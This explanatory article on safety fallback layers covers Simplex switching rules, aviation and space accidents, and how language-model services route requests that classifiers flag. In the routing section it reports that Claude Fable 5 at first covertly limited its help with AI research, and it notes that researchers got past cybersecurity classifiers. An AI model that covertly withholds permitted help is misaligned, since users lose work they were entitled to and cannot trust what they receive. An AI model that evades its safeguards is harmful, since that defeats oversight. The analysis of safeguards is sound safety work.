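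The allowed difference between sensors involves the same trade-off. The FAA says Boeing based the 5.5° limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. Suppose those differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5°. Two healthy sensors would then differ by more than 3° about 5% of the time, but by more than 5.5° only about 0.02% of the time. A 3° limit would catch smaller errors, but it would also switch MCAS off on many flights when both sensors were healthy.

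The A330's one-second timer never rejected the faulty unit on Qantas 72 because no single spike lasted long enough. Another monitor on the updated 737 MAX compares the stabilizer commands from the two flight control computers. It uses a counter that rises while the commands differ and falls while they match, and it trips when the count reaches one second. Such a counter can catch some repeated short faults that a timer misses, if they come close enough together.

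How strict the test should be depends on whether a spurious activation or a missing protection does more harm. A strict test makes sense for MCAS because spurious activations contributed to 346 deaths. Tests by Boeing and the FAA showed that the aircraft's basic stall behavior meets the rules with or without MCAS, so losing it for one flight adds little risk. The choice is harder for stall protection on an Airbus. A spurious activation can throw passengers against the ceiling, but switching the protection off whenever sensors disagree can leave the crew without it when they need it, as happened when ice blocked the speed probes of Air France 447.

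A better test can sometimes reduce both errors. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five new monitors that compare each vane's behavior with how a working vane should move, so they do not depend on a second vane being right. At takeoff, for example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up, then returns to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high angle and lose the current to its heater. If a vane fails one of these checks, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the display shows the pilots which vane has failed.

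The monitors come with the 737-10, which the FAA certified in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). US law requires new MAX aircraft to have this system or an equivalent from October 2027, and no MAX may fly without one from October 2029 (Federal Register, 2025).

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for vane failures and say the new monitors would have caught every one. That is strong evidence that the monitors catch known types of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones, since Airbus had not seen repeated spikes before Qantas 72. Boeing does not say how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane, which has to be weighed against the failures they catch.

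## The switching rule: thresholds, timing and conflicting conditions

Even with accurate readings, a layer fails if its rule switches too late or tests for the wrong condition. In a Simplex design, the rule must determine at every check whether, before the fallback can act, the advanced controller could take the system into a state from which the fallback cannot recover it.

### When control must pass to the fallback

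The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) requires that this region contain no unsafe state and that a system starting inside it stay inside while the fallback is in control. A state can be safe without being recoverable. For example, a car 10 m from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not crashed, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

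The decision module runs only at intervals, and the fallback takes time to act. The advanced controller's commands stay in force during both periods. Nobody has verified that controller, so the rule must allow for the worst command it could give. It may keep control in state *s* only if

Reach(*s*, Δ + *d*) ⊆ *R*

where *R* is the recoverable region, Δ is the time between checks and *d* is the delay before the fallback takes effect. Reach(*s*, Δ + *d*) is the set of all states the system could enter within that time under any command. If even one of them lies outside *R*, control must pass to the fallback now.

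Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes *v*²/2*a* = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, the car can cover another 20 × 0.4 = 8 m first. The rule therefore has to trigger braking at 48 m. Lower settings fail even though the brakes work perfectly:

| Rule triggers braking at | Distance left when the brakes act | Result |
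|---|---|---|
| 48 m | 40 to 42 m | Always stops in time |
| 47 m | 39 to 41 m | Hits the obstacle about half the time |
| 45 m | 37 to 39 m | Always hits it, at 3 to 5.5 m/s |

The 47 m setting is the hardest to catch in testing because the outcome depends on how soon the next check comes after the car crosses the line. Three test runs in a row would all pass about one time in eight.

The 48 m figure also assumes that the car's speed stays constant for those 0.4 seconds. If a faulty advanced controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, the car reaches 21.2 m/s and the rule needs about 53 m. If the speed stays constant but rain reduces braking to 4 m/s², the rule needs 58 m.

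In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built this kind of condition into a programming framework for robots. Their decision module looks two check intervals ahead, because the fallback also runs periodically and may need up to one interval before it first acts. They prove that the system never leaves the safe region, whatever the advanced controller does. The proof requires accurate information about the system's state and a fallback that can hold the system inside that region from any point in it. Their case study, a surveillance drone, also assumes no wind and only fixed obstacles that are known in advance.

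### Switching later

Engineers can usually prove safety for only part of the true recoverable region, so a provably safe rule tends to switch too early. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven region while the system runs. In their illustrative example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, but the initial proof covers only −1 to 2. When the advanced controller tries to move the value to 4, the software finds that the fallback could recover from there and extends the region to include 4. At 6 the check fails, because the fallback would let the value rise past 8. The software then searches for a short series of commands that brings the value back down, and adds it to the fallback. After two such repairs, the region extends to 8.

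Jäger and colleagues instead use several fallbacks and let the advanced controller continue while at least one of them can recover the system. Their test robot, designed for parcel delivery, must stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated 1,000 runs for each setup, reversing the robot's steering for three seconds in each run. With two fallbacks, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path at the switch, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with the individual fallbacks. The robot never exceeded the 1 m limit, although the rule checked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead.

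With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed by more than 11 m in the worst case. The model had left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but the two together still broke it three times in 43 interventions. Only 0.75 seconds worked in every setup. Permissive rules leave less margin for errors in the model, so engineers need to measure the real delays before adopting such a rule. Here, the permissive rule gained only 3 to 5 cm in simulation.

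### Switching back

Once the danger has passed, the layer has to decide when to return control. Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dynamic Simplex* that many designs never return it, which can delay the system's task or prevent it from finishing. Returning control too early could put the system back in danger, but the decision need not be rushed because the fallback is already in control. Their design for self-driving cars uses that time to simulate many possible futures before switching back.

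Using the same threshold to switch in both directions can cause chattering, where the system switches rapidly back and forth between modes. Suppose a car following a truck switches to its fallback whenever the gap is under 48 m. If the gap stays close to 48 m and the sensor readings vary by half a meter, the mode can change at almost every check, up to ten times a second. Lecture slides from TU Delft give two standard remedies, hysteresis and a minimum dwell time.

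Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. The car might switch to the fallback at 48 m but return only at 55 m. Desai and colleagues define a stricter "safer" region for the return, from which no command can take the system out of the safe region within two check intervals. They note that enlarging this region, or checking more often, lets the advanced controller run for more of the time but can make chattering more likely.

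A minimum dwell time forces the layer to stay in each new mode for a set period, which is dangerous if it delays the switch to the fallback. A car that must stay with its advanced controller for one second after returning to it can travel 20 m before the layer may intervene, which makes the 48 m threshold far too short. Applying the minimum only to time spent in the fallback is safer. Luo and colleagues similarly penalize frequent switching only in the decision to return to the advanced controller, because the same penalty on switches to the fallback could compromise safety.

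### How two stable controllers can make an unstable system

Chattering can also make a system unstable. Two controllers may each remove an error when used alone, yet make it grow when the layer alternates between them. As an invented example, let *x* be a position error and *y* a speed error. In each step, controller A changes (*x*, *y*) to (0, 2*x*), and controller B changes it to (2*y*, 0).

| Step | A alone | A and B in turn | Two steps of A, then B |
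|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 8) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (16, 0) | (0, 0) |

Controller A or controller B alone removes any error within two steps. If they alternate at every step, the error doubles each time, because B takes over just when A has turned the position error into a speed error. If A keeps control for a second step, it removes the error before B takes over.

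In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable linear systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. Their condition is

*N*(*t*₀, *t*) ≤ *N*₀ + (*t* − *t*₀)/τ

where *N*(*t*₀, *t*) is the number of switches between times *t*₀ and *t*, and τ is the average dwell time. The chatter bound *N*₀ allows for short bursts of switching. If *N*₀ is 3 and τ is 2 seconds, the layer may switch up to eight times in any ten seconds, and some of those switches may come close together. For stable linear systems there is always a τ long enough to guarantee stability, whatever the value of *N*₀.

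The proof uses a measure *V* of how far the system is from its target, with a separate version of *V* for each controller. While a controller is active, its *V* shrinks at a rate of at least 2λ. At a switch, the new controller's *V* may be up to µ times the old one. One switch followed by τ seconds of control therefore multiplies *V* by at most µe^(−2λτ). This is below 1, so that *V* keeps shrinking, if

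τ > ln µ / 2λ

With µ = 4 and 2λ = 1 per second, an average dwell time of more than about 1.4 seconds guarantees stability. Some systems stay stable with faster switching, since the calculation uses the worst-case jump at every switch.

The theorem assumes that all the controllers steer the system toward the same equilibrium. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (2024) also describes this as the natural setting for dwell-time conditions. Two controllers that keep a robot on the same path may meet the assumption, but a controller that holds a car at 20 m/s and a fallback that stops it do not, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. For systems with delays, Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, guarantee stability only if the delays stay below a limit and the average dwell time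 is long enough.

Hespanha and Morse also explain that a fixed minimum dwell time can be dangerous in nonlinear systems because the state may grow without limit before the wait is over. Hysteresis avoids the fixed wait. In the supervisory system they analyze, the layer changes controllers only when another controller's score is better by a set percentage. They prove that this keeps switching slow on average, even with noisy measurements.

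### Lufthansa 2904

Good timing does not help if the rule tests the wrong condition. On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 touched down at Warsaw in heavy rain, but its ground spoilers and thrust reversers did not deploy for about nine seconds. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that had to hold:

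| Braking device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear |
| Wheel brakes | Sufficient wheel speed on both main landing gears |

Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual. The manual allowed this because the extra speed protects against a sudden loss of lift. But *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains in its commentary that if the loss never comes, the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight at touchdown.

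The pilot also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down first, 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the crew believed both sides were down. The left gear did not register a landing until nine seconds and 755 m later, so until then the weight condition was not met on the left side. The wheel-speed alternative was not met either, probably because the left wheels were not firmly on the runway and the tires were sliding on water.

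The spoilers and reversers then began to work, but the wheel brakes took about four more seconds. The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

Both of the spoiler rule's ways of detecting a landing required the left and right wheels to be firmly on the ground, so they were less separate than they seemed. This requirement conflicted with the pilots' response to the wind, because the extra speed and the bank both delayed the point at which the computers detected the landing.

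The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the braking design had also affected their actions. The tailwind was about 18 knots, well over the 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. But the rule probably mattered a good deal too. Once on the ground, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 m/s² on average. At that rate, braking from first contact would have stopped it after about 1,800 m, some 200 m before the end of the runway. This estimate is optimistic because the devices take a few seconds to work, but even with a four-second delay, the aircraft would have reached the end of the runway at under 50 knots.

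The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override could have helped at Warsaw, but the DC-8 crash at Toronto shows that a crew can cause an accident by deploying spoilers too soon.

### Mars Polar Lander

The opposite error probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on December 3, 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, when the computer was supposed to shut down the descent engines. According to Spaceflight Now, the shock of the legs snapping open probably caused at least one sensor to send a false signal.

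The legs opened high above the surface, before the computer was ready to act on touchdown signals, but the software stored the resulting false signal instead of discarding it. When the computer began to act on touchdown signals, at about 130 feet, it read the stored one and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 50 mph, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

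The evidence is indirect because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) examined dozens of possible failures, including a parachute that did not open and a heat shield that did not separate. The board found "compelling evidence" for the engine shutdown but could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

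Engineers could have removed this fault simply by making the computer clear the stored signal when it starts to watch for touchdown, and require a new one. Tests should have revealed the false signals but didn't, because technicians had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, notes that nobody repeated the tests with the correct wiring.

The A320's rule required so much evidence of a landing that the system missed a real one, while the lander's rule required only a single old signal. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, as with the new vane monitors on the 737 MAX. For example, a lander could check its touchdown sensors against its radar altitude before it shuts down the engines.

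### A condition that is too narrow

A rule can also test its condition correctly and still miss the problem, because the condition covers too little. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars whose route planner gave faulty commands. The commands made the cars skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up their travel budget, often without risk of a collision.

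An ordinary Simplex rule, which checked only for driving dangers such as collisions, detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no safety layer. A rule that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

Some of these failures only waste time. But if a restricted area is closed because people are working there, entering it is a safety failure that the ordinary rule would miss. The drawback of wider conditions is that they trigger the fallback more often, about five times per run with the new rule compared with about once for Simplex.

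### Failing open or failing closed

The layer must fail either open or closed whenever it cannot apply its rule, for example because a sensor is dead or a calculation has not finished.

Failing closed suits a delivery robot on a sidewalk because it can stop almost at once and wait for help. A fault in the layer then delays the robot but does not leave it moving without protection. The stop also makes the fault obvious, and an attacker cannot remove the safeguard just by breaking the layer. Maderbacher and colleagues' software applies the same principle but uses a fallback instead of a stop. If it cannot complete a proof within a set number of steps, it treats the state as unsafe and leaves the fallback in control.

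Failing open suits stall protection on an airliner because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. Failing closed also causes problems on the ground, because a broken sensor or an attacker can halt the whole operation, and frequent needless stops give operators a reason to bypass the layer.

A rough calculation helps with less obvious cases. Let *h* be how often the safeguard is needed per hour, *T* the hours it takes to repair the layer, *C* the cost of an accident and *S* the cost of stopping. Failing closed is better if

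*S* < *h* × *T* × *C*

Suppose a chemical plant needs a certain emergency trip once in ten years, or about once in 88,000 hours. An accident with the trip unavailable would cost $1 billion, and a shutdown costs $100,000. If repairs take 24 hours, running without the trip has an expected cost of about $270,000, so the plant should stop. If repairs take one hour, the expected cost falls to about $11,000, and continuing looks cheaper. The calculation leaves out the danger of the shutdown itself and who bears the risk. Workers who could die in an accident may reasonably want the plant to stop anyway.

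Stopping an aircraft in flight causes an accident, so *S* is at least as large as *C*. Failing open is always the better choice because the chance of needing the safeguard before landing is less than one.

The best choice can also change within seconds. If an A320's computers cannot detect whether the aircraft has landed, they should keep the spoilers retracted at 100 feet but extend them on a wet runway.

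## How language-model services switch between safeguards

An A320's spoiler rule tests physical quantities, such as the load on the landing gear. A guard router has to work from text, and the same text can serve different purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. Because no instrument measures this difference, providers train classifiers, small AI models that sort requests into allowed and restricted categories.

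### One request to Claude Fable 5

Suppose a chemist asks Claude Fable 5 to help modify a component of snake venom that lowers blood pressure. The request involves toxicology and molecular design, two areas that Anthropic still restricts on Fable 5, but it could be ordinary drug research. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom, and Anthropic cites this to show how hard it is to tell good uses of biology from bad ones.

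According to Anthropic, the classifiers check the chemist's message together with everything else the model reads, including stored memory, attached files, web search results and content from connected apps. Text that the chemist never typed can therefore trigger a flag. For example, an article on viral toxins that turns up in a web search may be enough on its own.

When a classifier stops an answer from Fable 5, Claude reruns the request on Opus 5 and labels the reply with that model's name. Users who have turned off automatic switching have to edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which can also block the request.

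The outcome depends on both the model and the classifier. Anthropic has different rules for Opus 5 and 5.5, which are also guarded models:

| Model in use | Offensive hacking | Dual-use biology | Building advanced language models | Distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | An Opus model answers | An Opus model answers |
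| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No switch | No switch | Blocked |

The rule on building language models covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing chips for AI. Fable 5 at first covertly limited its help with AI research, but Anthropic dropped this policy within a day of launch (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

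After the router automatically switches a conversation to the fallback Opus model, the app stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable 5 again. This resembles the Simplex designs that never return control. Switching back automatically could cause chattering, because the flagged message stays in the conversation and the classifiers would check it again at the next turn. When users switch back by hand, the old message may still trigger another switch, even if the new question is about something else, and Anthropic advises editing it first.

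### What developers have to set up

Programs that send requests to Fable 5 through its API get no automatic switching by default. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the API returns a flagged request with the normal status code for success and marks the refusal in a separate field. A program that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as an answer. To get a reply from an Opus model instead, the developer must include a fallback in every request, because no setting turns it on for a whole account or session.

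The fallback works only on requests that include its setting, so an app can easily lose it. The app may include the setting with each new message but build the request separately when a user presses a retry button or asks for a new version of an answer, or when a tool returns its results. If one of these paths omits the setting, the app works normally until a classifier fires there, and then the fallback doesn't run. Testers will miss this latent failure unless they make a classifier fire on every path. Apps that run several agents have more paths to check, because each agent's calls need the setting and a refusal switches only the agent that received it to the fallback.

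Resending the same request to Fable 5 does not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. In all these cases, the safeguard works but the user does not get the answer.

### OpenAI's routing of hacking requests

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar router for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two classifiers that work in sequence. A fast one checks only whether a prompt or an answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the content as low-risk, high-risk but possibly defensive, or plainly harmful.

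The router sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post that summarizes OpenAI's developer documentation, identifies this model as GPT-5.2. Users at first got no notice of the switch, although a user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a promise to provide one.

OpenAI also kept a record of flags for each account. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, whatever their topic, until the restriction ended or the user resolved the flags through OpenAI's Trusted Access program. It makes sense to look at whole accounts because serious attacks take many steps, and each step may look harmless by itself.

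An account's record also includes false alarms. If 1% of harmless requests cause a flag, a developer who sends 1,000 a week gets about ten flags a week, while someone who sends 20 gets about one every five weeks. A fixed limit on the number of flags would therefore affect heavy users most. The blog post cites a user who reported being flagged in April 2026 while reorganizing interface code in their own project. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained".

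OpenAI describes a different arrangement for GPT-5.6, a later model family. When a request looks risky, the service runs an additional check while the user waits, then either continues the answer or withholds it. After a series of risky requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything the account sends, including requests that have nothing to do with hacking or biology. Further risky activity extends this period. Users can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without these additional checks, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not silently switch them to it.

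This arrangement is less disruptive for people whom the classifiers flag by mistake. They wait longer but usually still get an answer from the model they chose, whereas the older router sent them to a weaker model.

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI moved part of the switch into the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A flag then changes how Astra behaves without switching to a different model. Both descriptions predate OpenAI's newest models, so the details may have changed again.

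### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the service flags requests that score above a threshold. Suppose a request to repair a login page scores 20 out of 100, a request to look for weaknesses in one's own code scores 50, and a request for a working attack scores 90. A threshold of 80 flags only the attack request. But a less obvious request for an attack might score 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 would flag both attack requests, but it would also flag the request to check one's own code.

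Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but still set off the classifiers. Anthropic deliberately made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Engineers can calculate the margin for a braking rule from the car's speed and the delays, but there is no such formula for text, so the size of the margin depends on testing and judgment.

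In July 2026, Anthropic made its cybersecurity safeguards stricter after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often.

The new classifier's benefit looks small, at least for this technique. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which receives the requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier may still be justified if it also stops related techniques that would expose abilities only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic reports no evidence of that.

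In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its safeguards after launch. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

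Fewer fallbacks could also mean that the classifier misses more harmful requests, since raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. The retraining suggests that the classifier became better at telling cases apart, and Anthropic checked that it still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement gives no detection rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update reduced protection.

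### Why most flags can be wrong

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier will usually be wrong when it fires. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, the share of flags that are right is

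*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Harmful requests missed per million requests | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 102 |
| Detection rises to 99.9% | 0.1 | 1 in 101 |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 11 |
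| 1 request in 100 is harmful | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Better detection barely changes the share of flags that are correct, while reducing false alarms raises it about ninefold. A flag is more likely to be correct among accounts with a history of suspicious requests (last row), so a provider may want to check those accounts more closely than others.

OpenAI's two classifiers use the same principle. Suppose the first sends 50,000 of the million requests to the second, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the second has the 99% and 1% rates from the example, it flags 89 harmful requests and 499 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 7 is right. But the two together miss 11 harmful requests, instead of the one the second would miss if it checked every request, because the second doesn't receive the 10 that the first misses. OpenAI requires the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity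 content, but the rate for harmful requests may differ because they may be easier or harder to recognize than other cybersecurity content.

OpenAI also tested the second classifier on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, and 37.1% of its flags were right. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. The share of correct flags could be higher or lower in everyday use, because real traffic probably contains a smaller share of harmful requests, which would lower it, but also many easy cases, which would raise it. In a separate exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the classifier should have blocked, and found 132 misses.

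The harm a wrong flag does depends on how the service responds to it. If the user only gets a slightly weaker answer, a provider can reasonably accept 100 false alarms to stop one dangerous request. Suspending an account over a single flag would be very hard to defend at that ratio. False alarms also take up reviewers' time, which OpenAI lists among its remaining risks because it can delay the detection of malicious users.

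Anthropic considers false alarms when it bills for blocked requests. If a classifier blocks a request before the answer begins, Anthropic charges for it in biology, distillation and language-model development, where its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026, but not in cybersecurity.

### How often Fable 5 falls back

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These higher rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure, because most sessions probably involve little biology or cybersecurity.

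All three figures describe Fable 5 around its launch. The July classifier would have raised the overall fallback rate and the August update would have lowered it, but the update's 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. If half of all fallbacks had come from biology, for example, the update would have reduced the total by about 43%.

A per-session flag rate also depends on the length of the task. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, points out that an agent may make hundreds of calls in one session, any of which could be flagged. If each call has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a chat with five calls has about a 5% chance of at least one flag, while an agent run with 200 calls has about an 87% chance.

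Staying on the fallback after a flag makes the effect larger. In the 200-call example, about 57% of the calls would on average run on the Opus model, because every call after the first flag does. Flags depend heavily on the subject, so this average is a poor guide to what a particular user should expect. An agent that designs web pages may never cause a flag, while an agent that audits a company's security may lose Fable 5 within minutes.

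### One model, different safeguards

The same model can have different safeguards depending on how people reach it:

| Access route | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|
| Claude apps | An Opus model answers, and the user sees a notice |
| Claude API | Refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry (June 2026) | Refusal, unless the developer's own software sends the request to another model |
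| GPT-5.6 in Codex | An additional check, then an answer or a message that the content can't be shown |
| OpenAI's most cyber-capable models through the API | Possible error message; repeated suspicious activity can suspend access |

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the API and Codex have different safeguards. Some API safeguards also vary by customer. OpenAI may block individual requests from organizations whose data it does not retain, in addition to the access limits that apply to everyone.

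Suspensions can affect many people who did nothing suspicious. If a company's app serves 10,000 people without giving OpenAI a separate identifier for each, one person's requests can lead OpenAI to suspend access for the whole company. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after a human review and warnings.

Safeguards can also differ between services because updates reach them at different times. Anthropic's new biology classifier reached the Claude apps and Anthropic's developer platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, the same health question could get an answer from Fable 5 in the app and a refusal through another company's cloud service. A test on one service therefore does not show how the model behaves on another, so testers need to repeat it on every service people use and after each update.

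### When the check or the fallback fails

If a classifier crashes or takes too long, the service must either answer without the check (failing open) or refuse (failing closed). OpenAI puts the reliability of its two classifiers above 99.9%, which still allows up to 1,000 failed checks per million requests. For agents that can take sensitive actions in cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a review is unavailable.

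The fallback model can be unavailable too. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic's API returns a refusal and names the model to retry, according to Bricken and colleagues. This is safe, but even a correctly configured app can return refusals when Opus 4.8 is busy.

A classifier can also catch a problem too late, as sometimes happens when Fable 5 has already written part of its answer. With Anthropic's automatic fallback on the API, the user keeps the text already received, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. A slower classifier can therefore let more of a dangerous answer reach the user.

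Some people also deliberately try to get harmful requests past the classifiers, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent this completely.

The fallback model may have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. One of Anthropic's outside partners found Fable 5's protections against harmful hacking requests more robust than those of Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when a hacking classifier flags a request. The switch therefore sends suspicious requests to a model that is easier to misuse but can do less damage, which is reasonable as long as the difference in ability is large enough to outweigh the weaker safeguards.

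Providers need to recheck that a routing rule is safe whenever they change the fallback model. At launch, Fable 5's biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to Opus 5, which is better at biology and has similar biology safeguards. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. If the next fallback is better at those tasks, the same routing rule could send dangerous requests to a model that can carry them out.

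## Data and settings lost during a change of mode

A layer can switch at the right moment to a suitable fallback and still cause an accident, because the fallback may lack data it needs. For example, a backup signaling computer with no record of a speed limit will let trains exceed it. Four kinds of data have to survive a switch or restart:

| Data | Example | Danger if the data disappears |
|---|---|---|
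| Current state | Which train is on which stretch of track | The new controller sends a second train there |
| Active restrictions | A temporary speed limit near a level crossing | Trains pass at full speed |
| Timers | A burner needs five minutes of fresh air before it relights | The burner relights amid unburned gas |
| Pending commands | An order to add 10 liters of acid to a tank | The tank gets no acid, or gets 20 liters |

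Some losses have a safe remedy. If the burner's new controller has no record of how much of the five minutes has passed, it can restart the timer from zero. Designers can also make commands safe to repeat by stating a target. For example, "Fill the tank to 50 liters" gives the same result whether the controller carries it out once or twice. Lost restrictions are more dangerous, because an empty list of speed limits can mean either that the limits were lost or that the line has none.

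Some data should not carry over when the mode changes. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software kept an old touchdown signal. Designers therefore have to decide, for each item, whether the new controller should copy it, rebuild it from sensor readings or start without it.

### Hot, warm and cold standby

How much data a backup has when it takes over depends on the type of standby:

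| Standby | Before the switch | At the switch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Runs in step with the active computer | Already has all the data | Bad data can stop both computers |
| Warm | Runs with only part of the data | Has to rebuild the rest | The rebuilding can fail |
| Cold | Switched off or idle | Has to start up and load stored data | Slow, and the stored data may be old |

A hot standby takes over fastest, but it is so similar to the active computer that the same fault can disable both, as happened with Ariane 501's identical backup. A warm standby reduces this danger because it copies only some of the data. However, the software that rebuilds the missing data may run only during a switch, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years.

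### The Therac-25

A change of mode can also fail within a single computer, if one part of the system has changed and another has not. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on the order or timing of separate processes. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two race conditions in the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects.

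The machine treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the electron position, a concentrated beam of electrons would reach the patient.

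This happened on March 21, 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron, all within about eight seconds:

| Step | Beam settings | Turntable setting |
|---|---|---|
| The operator enters X-ray mode and moves to the bottom of the screen | X-ray | X-ray |
| The computer begins setting the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds, and soon stops checking for edits | X-ray | X-ray |
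| The operator changes the mode to electron and returns to the bottom of the screen | X-ray | Electron |
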